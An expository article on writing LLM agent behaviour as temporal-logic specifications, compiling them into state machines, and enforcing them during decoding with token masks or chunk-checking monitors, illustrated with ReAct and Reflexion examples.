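# Declarative specifications of LLM agent behaviour enforced during decoding

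## Agents, state machines and constrained text generation

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent is such a model run in a loop. Its text can call tools, such as a search engine or a payment system, and the results are added to the text it continues. Developers usually want an agent to follow steps in a certain order, for instance to look up a fact before answering or to obtain approval before paying a refund. They can write that order as a specification, a formal statement of which sequences of steps the agent may produce, without saying how to enforce it. Software can then turn the specification into a state machine and use it to check or restrict the model's text during decoding, when the model generates its output. This approach combines two older lines of work, program verification and constrained text generation.

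### How a model produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, called the context, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For a token $v$ with score $\ell(v)$,

$$p(v) = \frac{\exp(\ell(v))}{\sum_{w} \exp(\ell(w))}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A sampler draws one token according to these probabilities, or simply takes the likeliest, and appends it to the context. Then the computation starts again with a context one token longer. The probability of a whole sequence is therefore a product, as Yongmin Li, Ge Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdapTrack*, write it out: each token's probability given the tokens before it, all multiplied together.

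This sampling procedure does not look ahead, and each token it draws stays in the text unless an outside program deletes it. It also does not guarantee any particular form, so a model that produces a well-formed tool call nearly every time may still occasionally produce a broken one.

### The agent loop

An LLM agent acts through a surrounding program, which finds the tool call in the model's text, runs the tool and appends the result to the context. The model then continues from there. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known pattern for this loop, named for "reasoning" and "acting". It gave a model commands to search for a Wikipedia page, look up a string within the page, and finish with an answer. The prompt contained a few worked examples in which free-form "thoughts" alternate with these actions. A thought only adds to the context, whereas an action brings back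 an observation from outside.

Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2023), in *Formally Specifying the High-Level Behavior of LLM-Based Agents*, print a run of this kind, in which a marker string, or state label, opens each step. Shortened, it goes like this:

| Step | State label | Content | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `[Question]` | Whom did Matt Groening name the *Simpsons* character Milhouse after? | User |
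| 2 | `[Thought]` | A search for Milhouse should do | Model |
| 3 | `[Action]` | Search | Model |
| 4 | `[Action Input]` | Milhouse | Model |
| 5 | `[Observation]` | Opening of the article, without the origin of the name | Tool |
| 6 | `[Thought]` | The origin is missing; try looking up "named after" | Model |
| 7 | `[Action]` | Lookup | Model |
| 8 | `[Action Input]` | named after | Model |
| 9 | `[Observation]` | A sentence naming President Nixon, middle name Milhous | Tool |
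| 10 | `[Final Thought]` | So the answer is Nixon | Model |
| 11 | `[Answer]` | Richard Nixon | Model |

The program that runs the loop stops the model whenever the model's text reaches the label `[Observation]`. Otherwise the model would make up a search result.

A trace is the ordered record of what an agent did, and the same run can yield different traces depending on what is recorded. As a list of state labels, the trace of the Milhouse run has eleven entries. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) records only the tool calls, each with its name, arguments, result and position, so its trace of the same run has two entries, a search and a lookup. A rule can only concern what the trace contains, so rules over tool calls cannot check whether the agent wrote down a thought before acting, while state labels alone leave out what it searched for.

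### Token masks

A developer with access to the sampler's list of token probabilities can exclude tokens from it. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the general procedure. At each step, a checker tries every token in the vocabulary as a continuation of the text so far, and marks it 1 if the longer text still satisfies the constraints and 0 if it does not. These ones and zeros form the token mask, which sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero. The sampler then draws from the remaining tokens.

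The remaining probabilities no longer add up to one, so the software rescales them. If $A$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability of each token in $A$ is

$$p_{\text{mask}}(v) = \frac{p(v)}{\sum_{w \in A} p(w)}$$

and the probability of every other token is zero.

Suppose an agent has just received a search result, and its rules let it either think again or move to its final thought, but not launch another action immediately. For simplicity, suppose the model chooses among only three tokens, with probabilities of 0.60 for "Action", 0.30 for "Thought" and 0.10 for "Final". The mask removes "Action". Dividing the other two probabilities by their total of 0.40 raises "Thought" to 0.75 and "Final" to 0.25, which keeps their ratio at three to one.

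In practice, software usually applies the mask before the softmax. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that adding minus infinity to a forbidden token's score at that point has the same effect, since the exponential of minus infinity is zero. The formula also requires at least one allowed token to have a probability above zero at every step, as *Constrained Decoding* (2026) makes explicit. Otherwise the denominator is zero and there is nothing to sample.

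*Attention Meets Reachability* proves that if generation with a mask ends, the finished text satisfies the constraint. That condition is important and is discussed further below. The guarantee covers only the text's form. Rescaling probabilities one token at a time can also bias which complete text the model produces, which may reduce accuracy.

### Finite-state machines

When rules govern the order of steps, a finite-state machine usually determines which tokens the mask allows. It consists of a finite set of states, the permitted moves between them, a start state and an end state. Crouse and colleagues define their agents with these four parts and use one state for each kind of step.

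A machine that fits the Milhouse run has seven states, one for each distinct label. It starts at Question and moves through Thought, Action and Action Input to Observation. From there it can either return to Thought or go on to Final Thought and then Answer, the end state. The machine accepts a trace that starts at Question, makes only permitted moves and ends at Answer. It accepts the Milhouse trace, which goes round the loop twice. A trace that jumps from Thought to Answer fails as soon as it makes that jump. A trace that stops after the second observation also fails because it never reaches Answer, even though all its moves are permitted.

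The fork at Observation also produces the mask in the worked example. From that state, the machine can move only to Thought or Final Thought, so the mask excludes any label beginning with "Action". The software can determine this from the current state alone, without rereading the run or counting the searches so far, so the check takes little computation.

### Temporal logic on runs that end

Drawing a state machine by hand gets awkward as rules accumulate. Temporal logic adds operators about order in time to ordinary logic, so a developer can state the rules one at a time and have software build the machine. Pnueli (1977), in *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, applied it to program correctness. He singled out invariance, where a condition holds throughout an execution, and eventuality, where one situation guarantees that another will follow at some later time. Earlier work had concentrated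 on programs that take an input, compute and stop. Pnueli also wanted to cover programs such as operating systems, for which "halting is rather an abnormal situation".

Classical temporal logic interprets its formulas over infinite sequences, but an agent's run stops, either with an answer or because it exhausts a budget. Yao and colleagues, for example, allowed seven steps on one set of questions. One remedy, used by Alpern and Schneider in *Defining Liveness* (1985), is to turn a terminating run into an infinite one by repeating its last state forever. The other is to redefine the operators for finite traces. De Giacomo and Vardi worked out the properties of this version of the logic in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), and researchers on agents have largely adopted it. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and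 colleagues define an agent's plan as a finite sequence of actions and evaluate it by the finite-trace rules.

The specifications rely mainly on four operators. In the definitions below, φ and ψ stand for any conditions on a step, and the examples refer to the numbered steps of the Milhouse run.

| Operator | Holds at step *i* when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| next φ | a step *i* + 1 exists and φ holds there | At step 3, "next Action Input" holds |
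| φ until ψ | ψ holds at some step from *i* to the last, and φ holds at every step from *i* up to that one | At step 1, "no Answer until Final Thought" holds, because step 10 is the final thought and no answer comes earlier |
| eventually φ | φ holds at some step from *i* to the last | At step 1, "eventually Answer" holds, thanks to step 11 |
| always φ | φ holds at every step from *i* to the last | At step 1, "always: if Action, then next Action Input" holds, thanks to steps 4 and 8 |

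On a finite trace, "next φ" is false at the last step for any φ, because no further step exists. If a budget cuts the Milhouse run off right after step 3, the rule in the last row fails, although the agent did nothing wrong. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that "always eventually φ" means that φ keeps recurring forever on an infinite run, but only that φ holds at the last step on a finite one. A developer who copies a formula from an operating systems textbook can therefore end up with a quite different rule. Conditional versions are less affected. Elkoussy and Perez's example, that every search must eventually be followed by a citation, means what one would expect on a finite trace.

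The meaning of "next" also depends on what counts as a step. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives each of the agent's actions a position in the trace, but not the tools' replies. Counted this way, the step after the Milhouse search is the lookup, whereas in the table's eleven labels it is an observation.

The logic connects to the previous section because every finite-trace formula can be compiled into a deterministic finite-state machine, in which each state and possible step lead to exactly one next state. The machine accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula. Xiao and colleagues build their checkers this way. De Giacomo and Vardi explain that not every such machine has an equivalent formula. For example, a two-state machine can check that a trace has even length, but no formula of this logic can express that property.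 This limitation matters little for rules like those in the table.

### Safety and progress

An agent can break some rules partway through a run, and others only by stopping too early. Alpern and Schneider made this distinction precise. A safety property is a rule that something bad never happens. A run that violates it does so at an identifiable point, and no continuation can repair the violation. Xiao and colleagues give the example of a policy that requires an agent to get approval before making a refund. An unapproved refund violates this policy whatever the agent does next.

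A progress property, mostly called a liveness property in the literature, is a rule that something required eventually happens. In an example from Elkoussy and Perez, the agent must eventually close every file it opens. An open file does not permanently violate this rule, because the agent can still close it. Xiao and colleagues therefore use four verdicts for an unfinished run instead of two: permanently satisfied, permanently violated, temporarily satisfied and temporarily violated. A permanent verdict stays the same however the run continues. The open file is a temporary violation, which becomes a failure if the session ends before the agent closes it.

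A monitor can enforce a safety property by halting the agent at the first forbidden action, but halting the agent does not enforce a rule that it must eventually close its files. Elkoussy and Perez therefore check "eventually" rules only after the run ends.

A system that does nothing satisfies every safety property, as RWTH Aachen's lecture slides *Safety and Liveness Properties* note. For example, an agent that never pays a refund never pays an unapproved one. Yao and colleagues found that their model often got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. They counted these loops as reasoning errors, a category that made up 47% of the failed ReAct runs they labelled by hand. Their model dates from 2022, but any model that circles from Thought to Observation and back makes only permitted moves and produces no answer. A token mask can prevent the model from ending its text before the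 answer label has appeared, but the model may then keep circling, in which case the guarantee that holds "if generation comes to an end" never applies.

Many useful rules combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, the safety part of "No Answer until Final Thought" forbids an answer before the final thought, and the liveness part requires that a final thought eventually arrive. The formula that describes a ReAct agent also has both parts, since the cycle of thought, action and observation must repeat until the final thought.

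### Four positions on enforcement

Developers differ on how to make an agent follow its rules. Some use software to enforce the specification during decoding, while the model is still writing. Crouse and colleagues use a decoding monitor outside the model that checks each chunk of text after the model produces it, cuts the text off at the first violation and lets the model resume from there. This works even when the developer can reach the model only through its provider's interface. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) instead enforces rules about the order of tool calls by constraining the generation itself, which requires control over the model's tokens. Other developers write the control flow in a scaffold, a hand-written program around the model that determines when to prompt it, which tools to run and what happens next. Elkoussy and Perez, like Xiao and colleagues,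 let the model write freely and check each proposed action before it runs. Still others rely on the model to follow instructions and examples, as Yao and colleagues did in the original ReAct.

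## Describing an agent as a formula over its steps

Crouse and colleagues at IBM Research argued for compiling a specification into the decoder in October 2023 and revised their paper in January 2024. They objected that people built agents ad hoc. No single design suits every task, so a developer may have to try several, and without a standard way to describe an agent, each attempt means coding its behaviour again. Such code also interacts with the model only through its prompts and outputs, so running the agent can take several rounds of reprompting, each of which sends the whole context to the model again.

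They proposed a declarative approach, in which the developer states the desired behaviour "without concern for how it should be implemented or enforced". The developer writes a formula over the agent's steps, and the framework builds a decoder that makes the model follow it. The formula serves as a contract for the agent, and because it exists before generation starts, software can also use it for other tasks, such as checking a prompt.

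### The specification language

A specification has two parts, a list of states and a formula for the behaviour. Each state has a name and a label. The framework inserts the label to put the model into a state, and checks the model's text for labels to detect a move to another state. The model writes the text in a state unless the state has the flag `:env-input`, which means the text comes from the environment, or any source other than the model. In ReAct, the Observation state has this flag because a tool supplies its text. A developer can also restrict what the model may write in a state, for instance by limiting Action to the names of existing tools.

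The formula combines state names with a few operators:

| Operator | Intended meaning |
|---|---|
| next(a, b, …) | a, then b, and so on in order |
| until(a, b) | Repeat a until b occurs |
| always(a) | Keep repeating a |

The paper's formal definition also allows "if … then". The simplest example is chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons in writing before it answers. Its formula is next(Thought, Answer), and its Thought state is labelled "Let's think step by step."

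In short form, and with the Question state of the Milhouse run in front, the ReAct specification is:

```
next(Question,
     until(next(Thought, Action, Action-Input, Observation),
           Final-Thought),
     Answer)
```

Unless the developer chooses otherwise, the first state in the formula is the start state and the last is the end state. To change the agent, a developer edits only these lines.

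### From the formula to a state machine

The intended behaviour is easiest to compile as a regular expression, a pattern in which a star means "repeat zero or more times":

Question (Thought Action Action-Input Observation)\* Final-Thought Answer

Glushkov's construction is a standard way to build a machine from such a pattern. For each piece of the pattern, it records which labels can come first, which can come last, and which can directly follow which. When one piece follows another, it adds a move from every possible last label of the first piece to every possible first label of the second. When a piece repeats, it adds moves from that piece's last labels back to its first labels.

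| Piece | Can come first | Can come last | Moves added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four-step loop body | Thought | Observation | Thought → Action → Action Input → Observation |
| The body, starred | Thought (or the piece is empty) | Observation | Observation → Thought |
| … then Final Thought | Thought, Final Thought | Final Thought | Observation → Final Thought |
| … then Answer | Thought, Final Thought | Answer | Final Thought → Answer |
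| Question in front | Question | Answer | Question → Thought, Question → Final Thought |

The result is a transition table, which is all the software needs at run time:

| Current state | Permitted next states |
|---|---|
| Question | Thought, Final Thought |
| Thought | Action |
| Action | Action Input |
| Action Input | Observation |
| Observation | Thought, Final Thought |
| Final Thought | Answer |
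| Answer | None (end) |

The star allows zero repetitions, so the agent may go from Question directly to Final Thought and answer without searching. The machine sketched earlier for the Milhouse run lacked this move. A developer who wants at least one search has to write the loop body once before the starred copy. The compiler then produces two sets of loop states, but it can merge them because both allow the same continuations, and the result is the earlier machine. In the version of the specification that has no Question state, the start state defaults to Thought, so the agent must search at least once even though no explicit rule requires it.

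The machine stays small because a regular expression with *n* symbols has an equivalent machine with at most *n* + 1 states (Attou, Mignot and colleagues, 2024, *Constrained Multi-Tildes*). ReAct's expression has seven symbols, so its machine needs at most eight states, one for each symbol and a blank one before the first label.

Crouse and colleagues print a failed run from an agent whose specification they had loosened so that it no longer required an Action Input. Asked which film is loosely based on the Grimm tale "Iron Henry", the agent wrote a thought, named a tool, gave it no input and received a parsing error. It did the same thing twice more, then finished with a final thought, "Iron Man is the closest one", and no answer. The table rejects this run at its first move from Action to Observation. It would also reject the ending, since Final Thought is not an end state.

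### "Until" read strictly

The specification is meant to express the regular expression above, but under the logic printed in the paper, the formula has a different meaning. Crouse and colleagues state that their operators keep the usual semantics of temporal logic, in which "φ until ψ" requires φ to hold at every position before the one where ψ holds. In the ReAct formula, φ is the whole loop body, which holds at a position only if Thought is there and the other three labels follow in order.

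In the Milhouse run, the "until" part begins at step 2:

| Step | Label | Is this the exit, Final Thought? | Does a complete loop body start here? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Thought | No | Yes, it fills steps 2 to 5 |
| 3 | Action | No | No, a body must start with Thought |

The formula is already false at step 3, the second step of the loop, although the agent has done exactly what the developer wanted. Any run that doesn't exit the loop immediately also violates the formula, because the first position needs a Thought followed by an Action, while the second position needs either a Thought or the exit, so an Action there is not allowed.

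The outer "next" has a similar problem. Formally, next(a, b) means that a holds now and b holds one position later. Even if a is a loop that fills eight positions, b has to hold one position after the loop *starts*. In the Milhouse run, Answer would have to be at step 3, but it is at step 11. Taken literally, the formula accepts only runs that open with Question, Final Thought and Answer, so the agent could never use a tool.

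The same thing happens in the paper's specification for a chatbot, always(next(Chat-Bot, User)). Read strictly, the formula requires every position to be a chatbot turn followed by a user turn. A user turn is also a position, so no conversation satisfies the formula.

The ReAct agents in the paper do repeat the loop, so the implementation evidently follows the intended reading of the formula. But anyone who uses the formula in a standard temporal logic tool will get a different agent.

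De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2014), in *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring*, make it possible to pin down where the two readings part. They translate temporal logic into linear dynamic logic, which adds regular expressions to it. "φ until ψ" becomes

$$\langle (\varphi?\,;\ \mathit{true})^{*} \rangle\, \psi$$

which means: test φ, move forward one step, repeat as often as needed, and arrive at a point where ψ holds. The star repeats a one-step move. ReAct needs a star around a four-step move, and dynamic logic can express that directly:

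$$\langle \text{Question};\ (\text{Thought};\ \text{Action};\ \text{Action Input};\ \text{Observation})^{*};\ \text{Final Thought};\ \text{Answer} \rangle\, \mathit{end}$$

The final *end* means that no steps are left.

### A correct set of rules

Ordinary temporal logic can also describe ReAct, as long as the rules follow the transition table rather than the shape of the loop. One rule fixes the start, and each state gets one rule about what comes after it:

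1. Question holds at the first step.
2. Always: if Question, then next (Thought or Final Thought).
3. Always: if Thought, then next Action.
4. Always: if Action, then next Action Input.
5. Always: if Action Input, then next Observation.
6. Always: if Observation, then next (Thought or Final Thought).
7. Always: if Final Thought, then next Answer.
8. Always: if Answer, then there is no next step.

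If each step has exactly one label, these rules accept the same runs as the regular expression. They don't need a separate rule requiring an eventual answer, because "next" is false at the last step of a finite trace, so a run that stops at any label other than Answer breaks one of rules 2 to 7. On an infinite trace, an agent could loop from Thought to Observation forever without breaking any rule.

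Rules of this form also reject a run that a budget has cut short. *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2020) uses a second operator, "weak next", which is true if the condition holds at the next step or if there is no next step. With weak next, rules 2 to 7 become pure safety rules, which any correct but unfinished run satisfies. The developer can then add "eventually Answer" as a separate progress rule, and tell a run that went wrong from one that ran out of budget.

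The 2020 paper also gives a way to compile such formulas directly. Each state of the machine is a set of formulas that the rest of the trace still has to satisfy. For rule 4 alone, this comes to three states:

| State | On Action | On Action Input | On any other label | May the run end here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing owed | Action Input owed | Nothing owed | Nothing owed | Yes |
| Action Input owed | Failed | Nothing owed | Failed | Only with weak next |
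| Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | No |

The two kinds of "next" lead to the same moves and differ only in where the run may stop. When there are several rules, the software tracks all their outstanding obligations together. In the worst case, the number of states grows exponentially with the formula's length. For the ReAct rules the number stays small, because what the agent must do next depends only on its latest label.

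Such one-step rules are enough here because every label occurs only once in the pattern. Suppose an agent had to write a draft, get a review, write a second draft and send it. One-step rules would have to allow both Review and Send after Draft, so the agent could send the first draft unreviewed. The compiled machine avoids this by keeping two Draft states, one before the review and one after.

### Checking the examples in a prompt

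The machine can check the worked examples in a prompt before the model generates anything. Most ReAct prompts contain such examples for the model to imitate, and a missing or misplaced step in one can lead the model to repeat the mistake. A program finds the labels in the example, lists them in order, runs the list through the transition table and can report the first move that the table forbids. Crouse and colleagues count this check, which requires no model calls, among the main benefits of their approach.

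The prompts in their appendix make good test cases. Fever is a set of claims to check against Wikipedia, and its prompt describes a format that begins with "Question:" but gives a worked example that begins with "Claim:". A machine whose start state is labelled "Question:" rejects that example at its first line.

Their prompt for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several Wikipedia passages, includes an example about the elevation of the High Plains. The machine accepts the example, which goes through the loop five times and has 23 labels, but checking labels can't reveal two problems with it. They limited every agent to three loops in their experiments, so an agent that imitated the example would have run out of loops before it could answer. The instructions above the example also require the answer to be SUPPORTS, REFUTES or NOT ENOUGH INFORMATION, which looks like a leftover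 from the Fever prompt, but the example's answer is "1,800 to 7,000 ft". Restricting the text of the Answer state would have exposed this mismatch.

### Reflexion, a loop inside a loop

Reflexion, an agent design by Shinn and colleagues, adds self-criticism to the loop: the agent answers, receives an evaluation, writes a reflection on it and may try again. Crouse and colleagues specify it by wrapping the ReAct formula, without its Question state, in a second "until":

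```
until(next(until(next(Thought, Action, Action-Input, Observation),
                 Final-Thought),
           Answer, Evaluator, Reflection),
      Finish)
```

The Evaluator state has the `:env-input` flag, so its text comes from outside the model. In the compiled pattern, the inner loop keeps the moves it had in ReAct, but Answer now leads to Evaluator, which leads to Reflection. From Reflection the agent can return to Thought, skip to Final Thought, or move to Finish.

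The table shows two features that are easy to miss in the formula. There is no move from Evaluator to Finish, so an agent whose first answer was right still has to write a reflection before it can stop. The model may also finish after a bad evaluation or try again after a good one, because the machine reads only the labels.

### What the language leaves out

Crouse and colleagues deliberately left out most of temporal logic. The user cannot write "not" or "and", and the researchers left adding "and" and "eventually" to future work. They found the remaining operators sufficient to represent the range of existing agent architectures, and they give specifications for four: ReAct, Reflexion, chain-of-thought and the chatbot. The result is fair for designs like these, which consist of steps in a fixed order, some of them repeated, but it is weaker evidence about the rules a business might want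 to impose on an agent.

The language has no "not", so a developer cannot write a prohibition such as "no refund until approval". It also has no "and", so a developer cannot add a rule to an existing specification and has to work it into the one formula that describes the whole run. The language cannot express the eight rules above either, because they need an "and" between them. A developer can count repetitions only by writing out copies of the loop body. A limit of three searches takes three copies, which makes fifteen states instead of seven, and a limit of fifty would be impractical to write by hand. The paper's experiments kept the cap of three loops outside the formula.

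The largest omission is data. The machine registers that the agent wrote an Action, but not which tool the agent chose or what came back. In the HotpotQA example, an attempt to look up a phrase before any search returns the error "Cannot use Lookup without using Search first!" The specification can't express this ordering rule. Later languages can express such rules, and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* also lets them refer to data stored in the tools.

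The declarative approach remains in use despite these limits. Dantas and colleagues report that temporal logic and its derivatives have become the main specification language for agent plans. IBM now offers the *BeeAI Requirement Agent*, a declarative framework that treats everything the agent does as a tool, including reasoning and giving the final answer.

Cheang, Hulette and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (2026) tested how much a developer can change by editing formulas alone in *Learning Context-Free Grammars for Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Declarative Agentic Programming with Guarantees*. Their agent learns the grammar of a query language from logs of valid and invalid queries. At each step, the model picks one of a fixed set of actions, such as proposing a grammar, testing one or returning the final result, and temporal rules limit which actions it can pick. They built four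 versions that differ only in these rules. The version with rules against wasted work ran 3.8 times faster than the least restricted one, with no statistically significant loss of precision, the measure they cared about most.

The faster version also had a strict time limit, expressed as one more rule, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding wasted work. Recall, a second measure of the grammars' quality, fell from 0.56 to 0.18 on one of the three query languages. Still, the authors changed how the agent worked without changing its program, as IBM's researchers had promised.

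Their rules use "not" and refer to particular grammars, and one of them has the same problem with "until". That rule is meant to stop the agent from testing the same grammar twice unless the example data has changed in between. The printed formula has "always not tested" before its "until", and "always" applies through the end of the run. Under a strict reading, the agent can never test that grammar again if any other step comes between the test and the change of data. Deleting the inner "always" gives the intended rule.

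Two research teams with expertise in formal methods have published formulas that do not match their own descriptions. Developers without that expertise can have an LLM translate a plain-language requirement into logic, but Dantas and colleagues warn that this leaves a gap between the requirement and the formula. An easy precaution is to compile the formula and run it on a few traces whose correct verdict is already known. On the Milhouse run, this check exposes the error in the ReAct formula at the third step.

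## Turning the state machine into a decoding monitor

A transition table has no effect unless a program applies it while the model writes. Crouse and colleagues built two such programs. The decoder in their October 2023 paper works inside the generation process and changes token probabilities. The monitor in their January 2024 revision works outside the model and can only read, cut and add to the text.

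### Forcing a label with a token mask

The 2023 decoder begins by adding the start state's label to the prompt. The model then writes until it produces a label or stops, and the decoder consults the transition table:

| The model's text ends in | The decoder's response |
|---|---|
| A label that the table permits | Move to that state and let the model go on |
| A label that the table forbids | Delete the label, pick a permitted state and force its label |
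| No label | Pick a permitted state and force its label |

A tool's output doesn't normally end in a label, so the decoder takes the next transition immediately after a tool result. The run ends when the model finishes writing in the end state.

The decoder forces a label with a token mask. Suppose the only permitted state is Action and its label is two tokens long. The mask first removes every token except the first token of the label. Rescaling divides that token's probability by itself, so it becomes 1 even if the model had given it one in a million. The decoder forces the second token the same way, and the model continues from a label it might never have generated without the mask.

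The same mask can also restrict a state's content, for example to a list of valid tool names. The question-answering agents had two tools, Search and Lookup, so in the Action state the mask allows only tokens that spell out one of those names, and the model chooses between them. Once the model has written "Look", it can only complete "Lookup".

Crouse and colleagues describe the decoder's choice among permitted states as arbitrary. This is harmless after a Thought, since only Action can follow. After an Observation, the choice determines whether the agent keeps searching or moves to its final thought, and the model should make that decision. A mask can leave it to the model by allowing both labels, as in the earlier worked example.

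The decoder improved accuracy in most of the tests Crouse and colleagues ran, but it needs access to the model's token probabilities. They built it as a layer on top of Hugging Face's library for running open models, and tested it on two models, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 30 billion.

### Checking chunks from outside

Many developers use models that run on a provider's servers. They send text and receive text, and usually can't apply a mask of their own at each token. Even if a provider returned the full list of probabilities, the developer's program would have to send its choice back before the next token. A thought of 200 tokens would take 200 trips over the network. Crouse and colleagues therefore redesigned their monitor to check a chunk of text at a time:

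1. Ask the model for a chunk of text.
2. Split the chunk at the state labels.
3. Follow the labels through the transition table, starting from the current state.
4. At the first forbidden move, cut the text just before the offending label.
5. Find the labels that the table permits at that point, and append the longest string with which all of them begin, called their longest common prefix.
6. Send the corrected text back and let the model resume from its end.

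The text in the Observation state has to come from a tool, so when the walk reaches that state, the program runs the tool and adds the result before asking the model to continue.

In the Milhouse run, suppose the model writes a thought and then skips the choice of a tool:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Chunk | `[Thought]` A search for Milhouse should do `[Action Input]` Milhouse |
| Labels | Thought, Action Input |
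| Walk | Question → Thought is permitted; Thought → Action Input is forbidden |
| After the cut | `[Thought]` A search for Milhouse should do |
| Permitted labels | `[Action]` |
| Text sent back | `[Thought]` A search for Milhouse should do `[Action]` |

Only one label is permitted, so the longest common prefix is the whole label. The model resumes inside the Action state and has to name a tool. It also has to write "Milhouse" again, because the cut removed everything after the error.

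Suppose the search result has arrived and the model starts another action without writing a thought first. The table permits `[Thought]` and `[Final Thought]` after an Observation. These labels share only their opening bracket, so the monitor cuts the text back to the end of the search result and appends "[". The model then completes the label and so decides whether to keep searching, a choice the 2023 decoder made arbitrarily.

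The method depends on how the developer spells the labels. The 2023 labels were "Thought:" and "Final Thought:", which share no opening characters, so the monitor would have had nothing to append. A program searching for "Thought:" would also have found it inside "Final Thought:". The brackets in the revised labels solve both problems.

The monitor adds no requests to a run without errors. The Milhouse run needs three requests, one up to each of the two tool calls and one for the final thought and answer. An agent program without a monitor would need the same three, because it also has to stop for the tools. A program that prompted separately for each step the model writes would need eight. With the monitor, each violation adds one request.

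### Why a finished run conforms

The monitor's guarantee follows from a short induction. We call a text sound if its labels follow permitted moves from the start state, though the text may end partway through a permitted label.

Initially, the text contains only the start label, so it is sound. Suppose the text is sound before some request. When the model adds a chunk, the monitor cuts it before the first forbidden move, so only permitted moves remain. If the monitor then appends a complete label, it adds one more permitted move. If it appends an unfinished label, it adds no move yet, and it will check the label once the model has completed it. In every case the new text is sound.

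The run ends only in the end state. A sound text that ends there follows a permitted path from Question to Answer. The machine accepts such texts, so every finished run conforms to the specification.

The argument depends on labels never occurring in ordinary text, so Crouse and colleagues require that labels not be common strings. "Answer:" appears on many web pages, while "[Answer]" is rarer but could still appear. If a search result contained it, a careless program would treat the agent as finished. The program therefore has to treat everything a tool returns as part of the Observation, even if it contains a label.

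The program's parser, which splits the text, must also handle less obvious cases correctly. A chunk may stop in the middle of a label, so the parser has to wait for the rest. After the monitor has supplied "[", the model may write "1]", as if citing a source. The parser has to count this as a violation because a label is due there, even though the text contains no forbidden label. Finally, the guarantee applies to the compiled machine, so if that machine doesn't match what the developer meant, as with the strict reading of "until", the monitor will reliably enforce the wrong rule.

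### Where the monitor can get stuck

The argument doesn't show that a run will finish. Crouse and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, for every agent in the revision except the two simplest designs, direct answers and chain-of-thought. Greedy decoding gives the same output for the same input, apart from small numerical differences between runs.

When the agent launches an action straight after a search result, the monitor removes the label and appends "[". If the model writes "Action]" again, the monitor cuts the text back to the same "[" and sends the model exactly what it sent before. The model must then give the same reply, so if the first retry fails, every later one fails too.

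Whether the first retry fails depends partly on how the model divides text into tokens. If it wrote "[" as a separate token the first time, the retry starts from exactly the context that led to "Action]", and the error is certain to recur. If its vocabulary contains a single token for "[Action", the retry starts from a context that the model would not have produced itself, and the error may or may not recur.

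Random sampling gives the monitor a way out. Suppose that after the bracket the model writes "Action" with probability 0.60, "Thought" with 0.30 and "Final Thought" with 0.10. A retry fails with probability 0.60, and five in a row fail with probability 0.60⁵, or about 8%. On average it takes 2.5 attempts to get a permitted label. The probability that this label is "Thought" is

$$0.30 + 0.60 \times 0.30 + 0.60^2 \times 0.30 + \dots = \frac{0.30}{1 - 0.60} = 0.75$$

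which is the same figure the token mask gave in the earlier example. With random sampling, cutting and retrying thus leads to the same choice of labels as a mask, at the price of more requests. With greedy decoding the two methods come apart. The mask removes "Action" and takes "Thought", the likeliest label that remains, while the monitor keeps getting "Action".

In the ReAct machine, this can happen only at Question and Observation, the two states with more than one permitted continuation. In every other state, the monitor supplies the whole label.

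The monitor also can't stop an agent that keeps looping from Thought to Observation, since every move in the loop is permitted. The revised paper states neither a limit on loops nor a guarantee of progress. The 2023 version was better protected because its decoder always forced a complete label, so each correction finished a move, and its experiments stopped every agent after three loops.

Both protections would be easy to add to the later monitor. It could count failed retries at the same point and, after two or three, supply a complete label. It could also block the move from Observation back to Thought once the agent has used up its loops. With a cap of three loops, no ReAct run could have more than fifteen labels, and a limit on the length of each step would then guarantee that the run ends. However, some agents will have to answer before they have found anything.

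Token masks share this weakness. In August 2024, the software developer Willison published an explanation from Ted Sanders of OpenAI of why the company did not constrain output by default. Sanders wrote that failures under constraints were rarer "but more catastrophic", because a confused model could get stuck in a loop of technically valid output.

### Formal-LLM: planning with a way back

*Formal-LLM* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) rules out endless runs, but only for plans that an agent writes before it acts. Its agents combine tools that process images and text. A plan is valid if every tool receives the type of input it needs. For example, a tool that colours photographs must receive an image.

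Some tools take two inputs, such as visual question answering, which needs an image and a text. Each input may come from another tool with inputs of its own, so the program has to keep track of which inputs are still missing. It uses a context-free grammar, a set of rules for replacing a symbol with a sequence of symbols. For example, one rule replaces "text" with "visual question answering, image, text". The program turns the grammar into a pushdown automaton, which is a state machine with a stack, a list where the last item added is the first removed.

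The program plans backwards from the desired result. At each step it takes the top item off the stack and works out which tools could produce it. If there are several, it asks the model to choose from a numbered list and reply with a number only. Li, Hua and colleagues give the example of a task to name the objects in blurry grey photographs, with this plan:

| Needed now | Choice | Still needed afterwards |
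|---|---|---|
| Text | Visual question answering | Image, text |
| Image | Colorization | Image, text |
| Image | The original photograph | Text |
| Text | Image classification | Image |
| Image | The original photograph | Nothing |

The empty stack means that the plan is complete. The plan is valid, but not necessarily good, since it never sharpens the blurry photograph. Li, Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the automaton guarantees only validity and leave the quality of the plan to the model.

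Because the model only picks numbers, the method needs no access to token probabilities and works with any provider. It has to send a request containing the whole task description at every choice.

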